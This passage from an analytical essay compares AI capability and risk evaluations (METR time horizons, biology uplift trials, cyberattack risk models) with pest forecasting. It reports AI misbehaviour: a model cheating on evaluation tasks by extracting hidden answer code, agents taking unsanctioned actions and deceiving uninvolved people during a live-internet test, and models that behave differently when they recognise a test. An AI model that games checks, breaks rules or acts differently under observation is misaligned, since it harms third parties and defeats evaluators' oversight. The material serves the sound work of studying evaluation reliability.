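where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 16 hours and β at 1, the agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. For 99% success, the tasks would have to be about ten minutes long.

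A task's length only partly predicts its difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some factor other than length separates the first two groups, and it is comparable to the unrecorded competitor in a species model. If GPT-5 succeeds on the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is about 50%. In a job with tasks of the same length, where half are the kind it always fails, a sixth are the kind it always completes, and a third are mixed, its success rate would be 33%.

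### Doubt about the number and doubt about the method

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval reflects parameter uncertainty. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the estimate of where the model's success rate falls to 50% depends on very few results. More long tasks would narrow the interval. For now METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, a limit similar in concept to the forecast horizon that Yates and colleagues proposed for ecological models.

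More tasks would not have solved the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
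|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

This is structural uncertainty, because the three rows use different definitions of success. The first row's interval doesn't include either of the other estimates. An employer who needs working software should count a cheat as a failure. That choice is less clear for someone asking what Sol is able to do, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

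The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. The trend changed this much even though most models' new horizons were within their old intervals and METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models.

The software around a model can greatly change its score, even on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a version adapted to OpenAI's models. The lower score is better for comparing companies, but a customer who will run Astra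 with OpenAI's own software might reasonably care more about the higher one if their work resembled the puzzles. ARC Prize cautions that its closed, predictable environments do not capture the complexity of the real world.

### Other domains and human judges

The simplest test of transfer is to measure the time horizon on other kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for several domains, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with less detailed data than for software. Horizons grew exponentially in these domains too, but their lengths differed greatly. In an early version of the comparison, the horizon for operating a computer was about 100 times shorter than for the rest. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* illustrates how odd this was with results from the computer tasks, which took people a median of 112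 seconds. People got about 73% right, while the best systems of the time got a little over 40%.

Those scores are old. If the trend carries over and only the level differs, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of almost four years at one doubling every seven months, or a little over two years at one every four months. A forecaster who applied software's growth rate would have done much better than one who applied software's horizon.

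All these tests are scored automatically, and people can be harder to satisfy. On the SWE-bench benchmark, AI systems try to fix faults in real software projects, and a fix passes if the project's tests run correctly. Project maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to a news digest, *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). Maintainers also reject some human work that passes the tests, so not all of these rejections reflect a problem specific to AI.

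### Does AI make experienced developers faster?

METR's first randomised trial measured how using AI affects the time experts take to complete tasks. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the AI tools of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had believed it was saving them time.

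This result is consistent with the time horizon measurements. A model that can complete a task that takes a newcomer an hour may still slow down someone who knows the code well and has to check and correct what the model wrote. METR timed people with little or no background in the project, so a task it rates at two hours might take an insider much less time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but the intervals around both estimates included no change. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal. Some developers stayed out, or held back particular tasks, because they did not want to do that work without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the cases where AI probably helps most, much as tests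 of species models miss the invaders that died on arrival. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so citing it as a fact about today's much stronger systems is also an extrapolation.

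### From code to finished products

A developer who writes code faster may not finish more software. At a hypothetical company, AI raises the amount of coding by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

That could happen if coding is only part of the work behind each release, alongside tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Suppose coding takes a share *c* of the time per release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else speeds up. The time per release then falls to (1 − *c*) + *c*/2.8 of what it was. Releases would rise by 30% if *c* were about 36%.

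The 180% might also overstate the gain in coding, because AI can write longer code that does the same thing and developers can split one change into several. If it does, coding would have sped up less but would be a larger share of the work. The two totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Research without an answer key

Research is harder to score than coding because often nobody knows the right answer in advance. One possible test is to give agents the questions behind unpublished papers and ask the papers' authors to judge the results. This would separate engineering skill from the ability to reach conclusions an expert accepts, which benchmarks tend to merge. The test would need many papers, because even if experts would accept three in four results, a test with only two papers would have about a one in sixteen chance of both results being rejected.

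*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has added to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update. Progress on the coding tasks remained exponential. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar must be fairly low if none of the evaluations were useful, but performance on this task is rising too.

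The largest body of evidence from real work is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed its researchers' own assignments without human help. Between March and October the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The average conceals wide differences between kinds of work, several of which come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

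| Kind of work at OpenAI | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Software for running finished models | 25% |

Even within one company, AI agents' success rate on one team's work is a poor predictor of their success rate on another's. Agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the software that runs finished models.

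### How large is the gap?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these company figures with the benchmarks. Naam puts the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

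Part of the 33-fold gap arises because the two figures are based on people with different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three- or fourfold. The benchmark figure of nearly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes) is also uncertain, because it comes from extending METR's results with a general capability index, not from measuring today's models on long tasks.

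Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks imply. This depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two pairs of OpenAI figures above gives roughly:

| Length of real task completed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

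At 50%, progress is nearly as fast as on METR's suite, but at 80% it is slow. These estimates are crude because most of them extend the curve below the two-hour tasks it was fitted to, and because researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. Still, they suggest why the two camps can disagree about the same data. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail a fair number of short ones, perhaps for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as an unclear request. The first row is more relevant to an employer who can easily check the work and try again, and the second to one who can't.

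### Reasons to expect better transfer

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a model's score on one helps predict its scores on others. Naam, who is skeptical of these extrapolations, reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. When METR's measurement of Sol failed, it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

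Benchmarks of AI capability can agree with each other and still share the same error, as pest models in an ensemble can. Most benchmarks use tasks with answers a computer can check, and companies can train AI systems on such tasks more easily than on work whose success is hard to define. All the scores may therefore overstate how well the systems would do on messier work.

Sceptics have a poor record too. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, and Astra reached 62.7% within six months. That rise is a reason to be cautious about any conclusion from GDPx, a benchmark covering 11 fields from chip design to law. The best model scored 12% when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark in November.

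Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. After spending months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the increase, probably, to AI's own contribution. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) However, Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence, and Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

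The biggest advantage AI testers have over pest forecasters is that they can usually test a system directly on the new work. METR needs one or two weeks to measure a time horizon, and METR (2026) tried Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks during ten business days of access before its release. A company can do the same with a sample of its own assignments, and should trust the result over any published score. This works best when someone can soon tell good work from bad. If the agent's job is to choose a research direction, it may take years to find out whether it chose well. Waiting for real use to reveal dangerous behaviour or misuse would allow the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

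## Do AI risk assessments hold outside the tests, and does their error compound?

Before releasing an AI model, a company tests it for dangerous behaviour and tries to predict what will happen afterwards. Real use involves far more requests than any test, and people whose aims and skills differ from the testers'. The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### No failures in a thousand trials

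Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1000. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. But that rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, they would need about three million clean runs.

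The limit also holds only if real uses resemble the trials. Answers to a thousand ordinary chemistry questions are weak evidence of how the model answers someone determined to misuse it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each test query, measure the chance *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. This can be tiny even if every answer so far has been harmless.
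2. Turn each chance into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst query in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In this invented example, the first two rows are measured and the others are forecasts:

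| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The team tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Of the method's forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

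Those tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword, the estimates were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

The largest sets in the study were about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That assumes the trend stays linear. In models of spread, dispersal kernels that agree over a few kilometres can differ a million-fold at 50 km. In one application of the AI method, the forecasts were slightly too high, and the excess grew with the length of the forecast.

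The study deals only with the number of queries. Its test and "deployment" queries come from the same source, and its simulated attackers do not learn from their failures.

### From written answers to the laboratory

In biology, researchers have measured the effect of a change of setting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little biology experience on difficult written and computer-based problems. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

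Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence of steps.

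| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

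The two studies used many of the same AI models, so better models can't explain much of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The figures are not quite comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other completed tasks. A gap is still plausible, because a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and it is hard to learn from text what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

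Specialists had expected higher rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" with good records on other questions. The median forecast for the core sequence was 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without.

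The laboratory trial is also a test setting. A real attempt would be harder in one respect, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, but real attackers could have training, colleagues and more than eight weeks. According to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the trial, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. The models used also date from mid-2025. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but their first forecasts are a reason to treat these with caution.

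### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. The actions included attempts to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. The investigation found no resulting harm.

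Ten runs out of 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably be between 4% and 15%. But they were not independent, because some agents used accounts and material that earlier ones had left online. The rate also varied between models. AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 43 of the runs, and it accounted for 9 of the 10. The five models with no such actions had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate could still be almost 7%.

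The 8% rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Both probably raised the rate, although some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

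### When a model recognises the test

AISI also could not establish when the agents treated their actions as real and when as part of an exercise. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of the tasks it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.28%, although the rate in real use is 1%. If the two rates were swapped, the measured rate would be 0.82% and the rate in real use 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measured rate but not this bias.

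In the terms used for pests, this is a relationship shift, since the same request gets a different response.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and found that all six represented tests and real use differently in at least some layers. This difference biases a test only if the model's behaviour depends on it. Published rates of test recognition are hard to compare because some reports measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it writes or does, and a model could score high on one measure and low on the other.

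Ecology has only partial counterparts to an AI system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Some animals learn to avoid traps, so a trap count can understate how many there are. A nursery owner with illegal plants may hide them from an inspector. Both distort the records, but whiteflies spread cassava viruses just as much when a surveyor is in the field. The nursery is the closer match because its owner knows what the inspector is looking for.

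### Multiplying the steps of a cyberattack

Even a perfect measurement of what a model does would not reveal how much damage people will do with it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to bridge this gap for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the form

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

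An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. With ten steps at 90% each, an attack succeeds 35% of the time. If AI raises each step to 95%, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, so an error of five percentage points in each step changes the result by a factor of 1.7.

The team first estimated each factor without AI, from past attacks and expert advice. They then needed to know how each would change once an AI model could solve cybersecurity problems of a given difficulty. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they asked nine cybersecurity experts:

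1. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them. This took 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty.
2. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their estimates.
3. A computer drew one expert at random, drew all the factors from that expert's distributions, multiplied them, and repeated this many times.

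The third step preserves correlated errors. An expert who thinks AI will attract many new attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Mixing different experts' factors would remove some of this correlation and make the total look too certain. The method also preserves the disagreement between experts, as a linear pool does.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more about quantities when the AI model could solve harder problems, and these cases are the furthest from experience. The average estimate of total damage was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, as it was in the grape-loss forecast.

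Collecting human estimates takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the team used an AI model prompted to play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, multiplying them would make the total too low by a factor of 37. The actual gap between human and simulated estimates of the increase in risk could exceed a factor of ten.

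The AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For example, the damage without AI might have a best guess of $1 million but an average of $3 million because of a long upper tail. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.5 million but gives a narrow, symmetrical range, the average is $1.5 million. The risk model would show AI halving the damage, even though the best guess rose.

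An error in one part of a risk assessment does not always carry through in full to the total. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When asked to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the forecasters only roughly doubled their estimate. Novices with AI are just one possible source of an outbreak, so an error in estimating how much AI helps them changes the total risk by a smaller factor.

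After learning the real result, the forecasters lowered their median forecast to 0.2% and agreed more closely. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so their closer agreement doesn't by itself show that they became more accurate.

### Are such numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They publish the figures so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, since two people who both call a risk "high" may mean very different things. They also note that the nuclear power and aviation industries moved from verbal to quantitative risk assessment.

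Someone who rejects the numbers could reply that those industries can check their estimates against long records of component failures, but nobody has a comparable record for attacks using AI models that do not exist yet. The nine experts who accepted, out of 43 invited, may all share the same mistaken view of what benchmark scores mean for real attacks. People can also keep citing a dollar figure in policy documents long after they have dropped its caveats.

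The objection is a strong reason not to use the totals, but it doesn't provide an alternative. AI companies currently tend to set a capability threshold and apply safeguards when a model crosses it. Choosing that threshold still requires an estimate of the harm, even if nobody writes it down. The individual factors can also be useful when the total is not. If experts' estimates differ twofold on the chance of success and a hundredfold on the number of attackers, researchers know to study the number of attackers first.

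### How far the comparison with pests holds

Assessors of AI misuse and pest forecasters both have few observations of the event they fear, and both depend on links that nobody has tested in the target setting. In both fields, errors in different factors of an estimate also tend to share causes. For example, an assessor who overestimates how much AI helps attackers will probably overestimate several factors at once.

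The largest difference between pests and AI misuse is that attackers choose their targets. If one district in 1,000 is unguarded, a pest that lands at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting it, while a person who looks for it may well find it. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring for AI misuse than for pests. Defenders also adapt, so the damage could be lower than a model based on past attacks predicts.

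AI models also change much faster than viruses or insects. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial ran. Companies can repeat a written test on each new model within days, but these tests exaggerated how much the models helped novices in the laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests done in between.

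That plan depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer it to a few users first, watch what they do, and tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Plant-health officials rarely get that chance with a pest, and a company that publishes a model for anyone to download doesn't get it either, because it cannot recall the copies.

The comparison with pests therefore helps explain why a good test result may not carry over, but we cannot use it to estimate the size of the error. Species distribution models lost between about a third and two thirds of their advantage over guessing when ecologists applied them to new regions, and there is no reason to expect AI tests to lose the same share. The evidence for a gap between written biology tests and laboratory work comes from one pair of studies, which used AI models more than a year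 old.
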